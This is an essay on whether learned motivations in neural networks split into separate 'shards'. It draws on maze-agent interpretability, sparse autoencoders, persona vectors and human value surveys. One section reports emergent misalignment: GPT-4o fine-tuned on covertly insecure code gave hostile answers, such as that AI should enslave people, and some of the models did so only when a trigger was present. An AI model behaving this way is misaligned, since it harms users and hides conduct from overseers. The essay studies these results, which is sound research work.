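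Marking the same spot on all 11 maps worked only slightly better than marking it on channel 55 alone. The researchers scored each edit by the typical probability of a correct step on the direct route to the target, averaged over all the squares in a maze. In 13-by-13 mazes, channel 55 alone scored 0.647 and all 11 channels scored 0.695. The relative difference grows with the length of the route because the probabilities multiply. On a ten-step route with the same probability at every step, the chance of walking straight to the target would be 1.3 percent for channel 55 and 2.6 percent for all 11. Still, the ten extra channels added much less than ten times the effect of the first.

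Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits did. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they hadn't found. That is plausible, but some of the gap could also be because the edits changed one activation per channel, whereas real cheese changes a pattern of activations across the layer.

Grietzer also silenced channel 55 alone, which slightly weakened cheese-seeking and had no other effect that he could see. The parts picture predicts this kind of selective change. The effect was small, which suggests redundancy, but redundancy is compatible with either picture because separate parts can do the same job.

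The differences among the 11 channels are more informative. Marking a spot in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to work only in certain areas of the maze. A reply to comments on the LessWrong post described the channels as gates to slightly different cheese-seeking computations, which Turner called subshards. These could be components of one cheese-shard or samples from a continuous range of computations that respond to cheese in slightly different circumstances.

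To decide between these, we would need to know whether many of the other 117 channels track cheese weakly. Sorting channels by eye into those that track cheese and those that don't will produce two groups even if many do. The random channels in the control showed no sign of tracking it, which suggests a real gap between the groups. But the team later singled out seven of the 11 channels as the "effective" ones, so even the channels in that group differ in how much they matter.

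### Seeing cheese and wanting it

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of a motivation instead of a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a place that changes with the cheese's position. Under this definition, a map of the cheese is part of the motivation, and any motivation will break down into simple steps that don't look motivational individually. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help much with counting motivations, because a circuit that made the mouse avoid cheese would need the same map.

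The objection applies more strongly to the team's next experiment. They recorded the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze.

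This suggests that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the network. Grietzer proposed this explanation. It also accounts for why adding the vector does nothing, because the network already detects the cheese. In some mazes, but not others, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as it did with no cheese present. Hiding a juice pouch from a baby would stop the baby from reaching for it, but it wouldn't show that the desire for juice is separate from the baby's other desires.

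The team made a second vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could get farther into the top right, and took the difference between the activations for the altered and original mazes. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower that priority. The vector might instead make the network respond as if there were an open path to the corner, which would be another change in perception.

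The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went farther into the corner. They were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere. This could be evidence of separate parts, but they illustrate it with only one maze, and at a decision square both edits make the same route more likely. Measuring the interaction would require probabilities. For example, suppose the mouse takes the corner route 30 percent of the time without edits, 60 percent with the first edit and 70 percent with the second. If the effects add in logits, it should take that route 89 percent of the time with both. A clearly different figure would mean that the edits interact.

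### The missing corner goal

Mini and colleagues claim that the network pursues several goals, but they found circuits for only one. All 11 channels they identified track the cheese, and they list none for the corner.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the corner-seeking more closely. In a maze without cheese, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80 percent. To check that it hadn't just learned to go up, they tried a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step left, and the network gave that step a probability of 96 percent. They also considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese. But when they started the mouse in the top right with cheese in the bottom left, the network gave the move towards the cheese less than 10 percent. These results come from individual mazes,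 and the researchers relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the output. This evidence shows that the network responds to the corner, but it doesn't identify a circuit that makes the network do so.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), a study of the network's last convolutional layer, may explain why a corner circuit is hard to find. It reports that many channels in this layer favor a direction. High activity in channel 121 goes with moving up, and in channel 73 with moving right. These channels point toward the cheese when it is in the training corner, but often still point toward that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In a sample of mazes with the cheese outside the training corner and channel 121 very active, the mouse went up 95 percent of the time, although the cheese usually wasn't that way. Editing the channel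 in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 percent.

A commenter thought this was basically shard theory, because different components activate in different situations, each pushes for an action, and the network adds up the pushes. The post's author agreed. But these components push for directions, and the same ones lead the mouse to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another. If we count by mechanism at this layer, there is something like an up-shard and a right-shard. If we count by target, there are a cheese-shard and a corner-shard that share components, and if we count by history, there may be only one shard. The criteria therefore give different divisions in a real and fairly simple network.

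Shared machinery near the output isn't strong evidence against separate parts, because all of the mouse's motivations must end in one of a few movements. The goals could still be separate in earlier layers. *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) found that distance to the cheese had the most influence in later layers, especially the layer just before the output that predicts future reward. That could simply be because predicting reward accurately depends on this distance.

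Commenting on the LessWrong post, Turner wrote that "we looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them". The experiments show that the network contains components specific to cheese, which the team could alter without destroying the mouse's ability to get through a maze. This separates cheese-seeking from the skill of navigating. To separate it from corner-seeking as well, researchers would have to weaken each goal without affecting the other. The team partly did this for cheese-seeking, but their one attempt to weaken corner-seeking, by subtracting the corner vector, failed.

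### Goals in later agents

No later study appears to have completed that pair of experiments. Much of the research on learned goals in small agents still relies on behavioral evidence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, includes a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. In the test mazes it can reach at most three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys probably values keys too highly. Such behavior is good evidence of an unintended goal, but it doesn't show whether the goal has its own circuit.

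An apparent goal can also reflect how an agent perceives objects. Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents that seemed to prefer objects matching their training goal in color over ones matching it in shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal object through one particular color channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. On that account, the apparent liking for a color describes how these agents find objects rather than what motivates them.

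*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines how a network gets from a map to a route. It classes Mini and colleagues' study with work that finds what a network represents but doesn't analyze the algorithm it has learned. The researchers studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, and found channels that hold planned box movements. When they strengthened the relevant weights, plans extended farther across the board without fading, and the network solved a large puzzle. A mechanism like this could serve any goal, so it may help explain how the mouse uses the cheese maps. But Sokoban has a single objective, so the study can't show how two goals would compete.

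Goals may also be harder to find in other agents than the cheese was in this network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. The model's activations contained a rough map that encoded the positions of the agent and the goal nonlinearly. Researchers who looked only for a channel or direction that tracks the goal might have missed it.

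The most systematic recent evidence is about how successive rewards combine. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing each pair in 100 mazes and recording which object the agent reached first.

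The 108 agents trained without distracting objects had quite consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and the scores predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. An undivided preference could produce such a ranking as easily as a set of shards. Averaging over 100 mazes would also hide any tendency to switch goals with distance, like the one in Mini and colleagues' mouse.

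Brown and Young then predicted these preferences from each agent's training, using a model with ten hidden variables, one for each of the four colors and six shapes in the test mazes. In a simplified version of the model, an object's score is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's color and shape equally until they add up to 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
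|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After both rounds, the diamond shape has only half the value it would have had without the first round, because red already provided half the required score. Crosses keep their value even though the second round never rewarded them. The red cross now scores 1.25 and the red diamond 1, so the agent would still favor its first goal. The real agents showed the same general patterns. Values from the first round persisted, and a feature common to both goals limited how much the agents came to value the new feature.

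This makes it hard to divide an agent's values by reinforcement events. The 0.75 for red includes 0.5 from the first kind of reward and 0.25 from the second, but the total doesn't show how much came from each. Dividing the values by feature works better, since red, cross and diamond each have a value and these are added together. The features aren't fully separate, though, because the model predicted preferences better when training on one feature could also change the value of another. A version in which pairs of features had their own values did worse, which suggests that the values mostly add. But that version didn't allow training on one feature to affect others, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

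Brown and Young trained each agent only once and analyzed only its choices. Their ten variables summarize the behavior of networks with 4.8 million weights. Each variable might correspond to a separate circuit that someone could disable, or the same weights might produce all ten.

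## Evidence from language models

Finding out whether each of Brown and Young's ten variables has its own circuit requires a reliable way to divide a network's internals into units. Researchers have developed several such methods for language models. If a method finds the same units every time, that is some reason to think the units are part of the network rather than a product of the method.

### Features and random seeds

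A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of activations at every layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. The model has to represent far more than 768 things, so a single number seldom stands for just one of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate what is mixed together. It approximates each list $h$ as a combination of directions from a large dictionary:

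$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_F d_F,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are the directions, and nearly all the weights $z_i$ are zero for any one token. Training minimizes the error of the approximation while penalizing or capping the number of directions in use. Researchers then read the passages on which a direction is active to work out what it stands for.

A random seed determines the autoencoder's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same text in the same order, so they differed only in the seed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other, making the average similarity within pairs as high as possible. They counted a feature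 as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Only 42 percent of the features passed. The figure was 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still had clear meanings, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all as noise.

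Agreement depends on the autoencoder's design and training. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design that penalizes feature activity than for one that caps the number of active features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its results were robust to the seed, but it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier reports of high agreement came from smaller dictionaries and the older design.

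A larger comparison is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For every feature in one autoencoder, they measured what share of the other 95 contained a similar one. The average was about 75 percent, but few features were near it. Many recurred in almost every autoencoder, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

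Removing the stable features also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable features because those are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or meanings.

The unstable features seldom reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder. This is possible because the same space can have many different sets of axes. In three dimensions, for example, a direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of them. Two autoencoders could therefore cover exactly the same three-dimensional space and still share no features by the 0.7 standard.

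The unstable part of GPT-2 therefore resembles Pope's dense regions, since researchers would agree on where a region is but not on how to divide it. The stable part looks more like a set of separate components. A single network could contain both kinds of structure.

### Features made of features

Autoencoders of the same size could agree with one another and still give a different count from autoencoders of another size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, to see whether any found "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't divide any further.

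"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one then approximates the model's activations better, it had been missing something, and if it does worse, it is now counting something twice. Larger autoencoders do find features that smaller ones miss. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

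But sparse autoencoders also find features that represent combinations of concepts. Suppose a text always mentions one of three drinks in one of three rooms. Six features, one for each drink and one for each room, can describe every case with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "juice in the kitchen", can describe every case with only one active. An autoencoder trained to keep few features active will learn the nine, even if the language model represents drinks and rooms separately.

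Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large one. The second autoencoder represented each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features including science, famous people, astronomy, things German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation among the directions, so the Einstein feature may include something these parts don't capture.

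Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing one that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. This pragmatic conclusion is reasonable for autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the language model has no natural units, because some of the combinations result from the pressure on autoencoders to keep few features active.

### A ring or seven spokes

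Autoencoders might also disagree because some features aren't single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. A feature for a place's latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. The days of the week seem irreducible, because several models arrange them in a ring, in calendar order.

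The ring affects what the models do. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama answered 29. The researchers then moved the activations for one day to another day's position on the ring and replaced the rest of each activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

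A ring seems like a good example of a continuum, and a continuum would explain some of the disagreement between seeds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* points out that autoencoders can cover a curve equally accurately with many different sets of short pieces. Seven points on a circle don't establish that the model uses the space between them, but Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Phrases like "very late on Monday" moved the activations towards Tuesday.

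Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the space between the days more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activations around the ring in equal steps at an early layer and recorded how the model's output changed. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The change was smoother when they made the same moves close to the output. A smooth response to a late intervention is therefore weak evidence of a continuous representation, because few layers remain that could make the change abrupt.

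They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Explicit clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's estimate of a train's departure time by about a minute, but an equally strong push along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. With a sentence like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved straight from one day's position towards the center of the ring.

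Finally, Gupta and colleagues analyzed 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

This is close to the test with intermediate drinks proposed earlier, and it favors separate parts even though the days form a smooth shape. But a week has only seven days, so a model has little reason to represent anything between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as color for later work. The evidence so far suggests that continuous concepts may be different. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that color, temperature and age form curved arrangements, and that a model's answers changed smoothly as the researchers moved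 its activations from one value to another.

Counting is an intermediate case. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) reported a helix-like structure that tracks the number of characters in a line of text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looked for the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B and treated a helix as a reasonable target for improving how the model breaks lines.

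Plausibly, a representation is roughly as divided as the thing it represents. If learned motivations worked the same way, distinct rewards would produce distinct parts and graded rewards would produce a continuum. Experiments on how models represent weekdays can't establish this, because all these results concern representations in general rather than motivations. A model could have a stable feature for flattery and use it only to recognize flattery in novels, without being motivated to flatter anyone.

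### Dividing the weights

A shard is a set of computations, and a network's computations depend on its weights. Methods that divide the weights are therefore closer to the question than methods that divide activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list $\theta$ and look for components that add up to it:

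$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

They also require that the network need as few components as possible for any given input, and that each component be as simple as possible. For example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue might be one component even if it involves weights in many layers. Removing that component should change the network's output only on inputs for which that knowledge is relevant.

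Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks with known structure and recovered the correct components with small errors. But every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical by using much simpler pieces. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each piece takes 2,000 numbers to describe instead of a million. However, each piece lies within a single matrix, so someone has to decide which pieces belong together.

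*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. For each input, the method identifies the pieces needed and then searches for the most damaging way to remove any of the others, wholly or partly. It trains the pieces so that even this removal does little harm.

This requirement discourages duplicates. Suppose someone describes a computation of strength 2 as two copies of strength 2 plus a correction of −2. The three pieces add up correctly, and one copy is enough by itself, so the other copy and the correction count as unnecessary. But removing only the correction leaves a total strength of 4, which changes the output, so the description fails the requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than with activation-based methods. They also edited by hand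 the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the edit had the kind of effect they intended.

This is some of the best evidence that a language model's computations can be usefully divided. It is weaker evidence that the divisions are already there in the model, because Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They add in a footnote that calling the components a network's true mechanisms requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their model had also learned only to predict text, so until someone decomposes an agent trained with rewards, we can't use the method to learn whether the motivations for juice and for company would end up in different components.

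### Traits as directions

Some researchers start from a character trait and look for whatever controls it. In *Persona Vectors*, published in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues did this for three unwelcome traits: evil, sycophancy (which includes flattery) and a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, then subtracts the second group's average activations from the first's. The result is a trait direction $v$, which researchers can add to the model's activations as it runs:

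$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Since $\alpha$ can take any value, the trait varies continuously, but it can still be a separate component. That depends on whether changing it also changes other traits.

The angle between two directions gives a first indication of whether engineers can change one trait without changing the other. Suppose a model has directions for flattery and warmth, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving the activations 5 units against flattery also moves them 3 units against warmth. Engineers can avoid this by moving at right angles to warmth, though they then have to move 6.25 units to get the same reduction in flattery. So they can reduce flattery without changing warmth even when the two directions overlap considerably, as long as later layers respond to each separately. Those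 layers might not, because they are nonlinear.

Finding a trait direction is not evidence that the trait is a unit. Subtracting one average from another produces a direction for any two groups of responses, including flattery in French and flattery in English. Even a direction that works well may combine several components. If a model has separate components for praise, agreement and cheerfulness, and flattering responses involve all three, the subtraction will give their sum. Turning up that sum will produce flattery just as reliably as a single flattery component would.

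Checking whether a direction is specific to its trait is more informative. Chen and colleagues trained models further on flawed data and measured how far their activations moved along each trait direction. Movement along a trait's own direction predicted changes in that trait better than movement along the other directions did. But data designed to bring out one trait often strengthened the others too, and suppressing a trait after training could reduce a model's general ability. The traits seem to be partly separable, roughly as one would expect if they had overlapping components.

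*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a study of the Big Five, five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. The study's researchers extracted ten directions, one for each end of each dimension, and found that they could combine these directions by adding and subtracting. This suggests that the interaction terms are small, at least for moderate changes. The number ten came from the psychologists' scheme, so it doesn't show that the model has ten traits.

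### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to do one bad thing can change its behavior in unrelated areas, which we would not expect if traits were fully separate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

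In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The broad change didn't appear, which suggests that the flawed code alone wasn't responsible for it. Betley and colleagues also trained some models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and those models gave hostile answers mostly when the trigger was present. Shard theory would lead us to expect this dependence on context, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should affect views about enslaving people.

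This training copied examples instead of rewarding the model's own actions, but it changed the weights much as if every token in an example had earned a reward of 1. A narrow lesson can therefore spread through shared weights, just as the reward for reaching spread to waving. Suppose the logit for insecure code is $2s + n$, where $s$ is the strength of a general disposition to do harm and $n$ is the strength of a habit specific to code. A small step $\eta$ of the simple learning rule adds $2\eta$ to $s$ and $\eta$ to $n$, in proportion to their influence on the logit. The logit for insecure code rises by $5\eta$, of which $4\eta$ comes from the general disposition. If the logit for hostile answers is equal to $s$, it rises by $2\eta$, even though no example contained a hostile answer.

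In that toy model, many kinds of misconduct share one large unit, the disposition to do harm. A second possibility is that insecure code, dangerous advice and hostility have separate but overlapping components in the language model, so training the model on one strengthens parts of the others. A third is that the model has no relevant components, and any training shifts all its behavior to some extent.

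Later studies count against the third possibility. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues induced the same kind of change in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with only nine very small additions to its weights. They extracted a direction for misconduct from one altered model and used it to suppress misconduct in others, including models trained on different data. If the change were spread over everything the model does, one direction would probably not transfer so well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. They reported several features that mattered, above all one they associated with a toxic persona. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

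Telling one large unit from several overlapping ones is harder. Of the nine additions in Soligo and colleagues' model, six contributed to misconduct in general and two mainly to misconduct on the topic of the training data. This looks like a large shared component with smaller specific ones. But a shared direction might also be a bottleneck through which several separate motivations affect the output, much as the maze network used the same channel for moving up to reach both the cheese and the corner.

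The number of shards in Betley and colleagues' result also depends heavily on the criterion used to count them. Every reinforced example was about code, so grouping by history gives one shard that covers both insecure code and hostility. Grouping by target probably gives several, because a security flaw and a rant about enslaving people have quite different effects. If we group by mechanism, the main component may have existed before this training began. GPT-4o had already learned to imitate many kinds of writers, including malicious ones, so the new examples may only have made it more likely to act as a malicious one.

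An experimenter could check this by adapting the ten-choice test to ask an altered model five questions in one conversation. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being hostile, about 33 percent of conversations would contain no hostile answers. If the model instead adopted a hostile persona throughout one conversation in five and otherwise behaved well, 80 percent would contain none. Each question would have to go to a separate copy of the model, with only the opening text shared, because a model that has just given a hostile answer may continue in that style simply because it fits the earlier text.

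### One set of preferences

The work on traits looks for separate components directly. Another approach is to ask whether a model's choices fit together as if they came from a single system. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether the answers fitted one utility function. In their model, the value a language model places on an outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next, with average $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that it prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

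$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average value of 1 and $y$ has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models' preferences become more coherent as capability increases. This result isn't trivial, because a system that chose between each pair of three outcomes by tossing a coin would have cyclic preferences 25 percent of the time. It would prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, or the reverse, and no utility function can represent such a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also saw a practical risk that developers would adjust a model's outward behavior but leave its underlying values unchanged.

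Coherence rules out some ways of combining parts but not others. Suppose three shards rank three outcomes, and the model follows the majority.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | x | y | z |
| Shard 2 | y | z | x |
| Shard 3 | z | x | y |

Two of the three shards prefer $x$ to $y$, two prefer $y$ to $z$, and two prefer $z$ to $x$, so if they decide by majority vote, the model's choices form a cycle. If the shards' bids are added up instead, each outcome gets a single total and no cycle is possible, so even a model with a hundred separate shards could have coherent preferences. The results in *Utility Engineering* are therefore evidence against a majority vote among shards that disagree in this way, but not against shards in general.

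Shard theory predicts that preferences will change with context, and a test that puts every question in the same form can't detect that. Studies that vary the form have found a lot of instability in models' answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave language models a political questionnaire. The models' answers changed when the questions were paraphrased, and also when the models could reply freely instead of choosing from a list. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues reported that models' apparent cultural values also varied with the format of the questions, and that their values on some topics poorly predicted their values on others.

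These findings are compatible with high coherence in a single test, because averaging can hide instability. Suppose a model's utility for $x$ is 2 higher than for $y$ in one wording and 1 lower in another. The average preference is 0.5 in favor of $x$, which could fit a utility function well but would predict the wrong choice in the second wording. Similarly, if a model picks whichever option comes first 80 percent of the time, an investigator who averages over both orders will find that it picks each option 50 percent of the time and may conclude that it is indifferent.

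Not all of this instability is evidence for shards. A bias towards the first option is probably a quirk of how the model reads questions, and it has no particular target. Shards would be a more convincing explanation if someone predicted which contexts would change the model's preferences and in which direction. For example, a model that had learned to be kind to upset users and blunt with programmers should change its preferences when a user seems upset, whether or not the question is paraphrased. If any change in wording counts as a change in context, no pattern of answers could count against the theory.

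### Models that reason in text

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The opening post of the March 2026 discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* treats this reasoning as giving some imperfect insight into how models decide, whereas earlier debates about shard theory were almost necessarily abstract.

The participant who gave the most detailed reply thought shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, mainly because the models don't maximize anything and don't treat reward as their goal. But this participant expected both to change as models become more intelligent and reflective, and called the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to future systems. Another was unsure whether the theory still applies once the more agentic shards have taken control. Nobody in the discussion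 presented an experiment, and these opinions about how models behave don't settle whether the shards have boundaries.

A model's written reasoning can mislead about whether its motives are separate units. For example, a model may write that it wants to be honest but also wants to spare the user's feelings. That sentence names two motives, but the model learned from text in which people often write this way, so it could produce the sentence whether its honesty and kindness were separate components or regions of a continuum.

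Experimenters can also edit the text to test how it affects the model's decisions. Once a model has written that a user seems upset, that sentence becomes part of its later input, so it could activate a shard just as the sight of juice does. If deleting the sentence changes the decision, the sentence was part of the context that influenced it. Replacing it with other descriptions of the user, from calm to distraught, would show whether the model's kindness increases gradually or suddenly, though a continuous system could also produce a sudden increase.

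One participant suggested connecting this work to personas, which is promising because a persona, like a shard, depends on context and affects decisions. But a persona covers much more than a single desire, such as a desire for juice. If personas are the units, the traits that make up a persona should strengthen and weaken together, and it should be hard to remove one without disturbing the rest. If traits are the units, a persona is just a combination of traits that often occurs in the training text, and engineers could hold a model's persona direction fixed while adjusting its flattery without affecting its honesty.

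## Evidence from people

Researchers can edit a neural network's weights or retrain it from a different random start, but they can't do the equivalent with a person. Most evidence about how human motivation divides comes from questionnaires, and most evidence about its mechanisms comes from animals. Many of the researchers were asking whether motives come in separate units, though they weren't testing shard theory.

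### A circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals, such as security, pleasure and concern for others, that guide people's lives across situations. These values are much broader than a taste for juice, and a questionnaire about them averages over the contexts that shards are supposed to depend on.

Schwartz arranges values in a circle based on survey data. For *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) gave 6,059 people in 10 countries a questionnaire with 57 short portraits. Each portrait described what matters to an imaginary person, and respondents rated how similar that person was to them. The researchers calculated how strongly the ratings for each pair of portraits correlated across people.

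Multidimensional scaling turns these figures into a map. It represents each portrait as a point on a flat surface and adjusts the points until portraits with similar patterns of answers lie close together. If people who care about obedience usually care about safety too, but seldom about adventure, then obedience and safety will be close together and adventure will be far from both. On Schwartz's maps, values that people can easily pursue together are close to each other, and values that conflict are roughly opposite.

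In 1992 Schwartz divided the circle into 10 values, but he called the division "arbitrary" and said the differences between values could be seen as continuous. He later compared it to the circle of colors, in which red shades into orange. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that if values form such a continuum, researchers can divide it in any number of ways. They can choose a few broad values or many narrow ones to suit the aims of a study.

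The 2012 revision has 19 values. Schwartz and his coauthors looked for definitions that combined several ideas, then checked whether earlier data separated those ideas. Concern for all people and for nature, for example, became three values: justice for everyone, protecting nature, and tolerance. Self-direction became freedom of thought and freedom of action. The data did not support some of the proposed splits. Stimulation, for instance, remained one value because questions about excitement, novelty and challenge stayed together on earlier maps.

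They tested the result by trying to draw a border around each value's portraits on each map. In 12 of their 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had a region of their own. But they could also divide the same maps more coarsely, into the 10 original values in 13 samples and into four still broader groups in all 15.

Finding 19 regions doesn't show that there are gaps between them. Suppose 360 questions are spaced evenly around a circle, and people answer two questions more similarly the closer together they are. A researcher who asks three neighboring questions at each of 10 evenly spaced points will find 10 regions. If she does the same at 19 points, she will find 19, and adding points will keep adding regions until errors in the answers blur the borders. Schwartz and his coauthors likewise wrote three portraits for each narrow definition. To look for gaps, they would have needed portraits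 that fell between the definitions.

A gap between values can come from the choice of questions. Earlier maps often had an empty space between power and security. Schwartz and colleagues filled it with a new value called face, which combines protecting one's public image with avoiding humiliation. Earlier questionnaires had few or no questions about face, which at least partly explains the gap.

The finer division describes people better for some purposes. In an earlier Italian sample, the broad value that covered justice, nature and tolerance correlated with age at only 0.09. In the 2012 Italian sample, older people cared more about nature (0.26) and justice (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). The 19 values also predicted beliefs somewhat more accurately, explaining 16.5 percent of the variation in whether people thought it hard to get ahead without lots of money, compared with 14.3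 percent for the 10 broader values. The desire for wealth and resources was the strongest predictor, while the desire to control other people added nothing.

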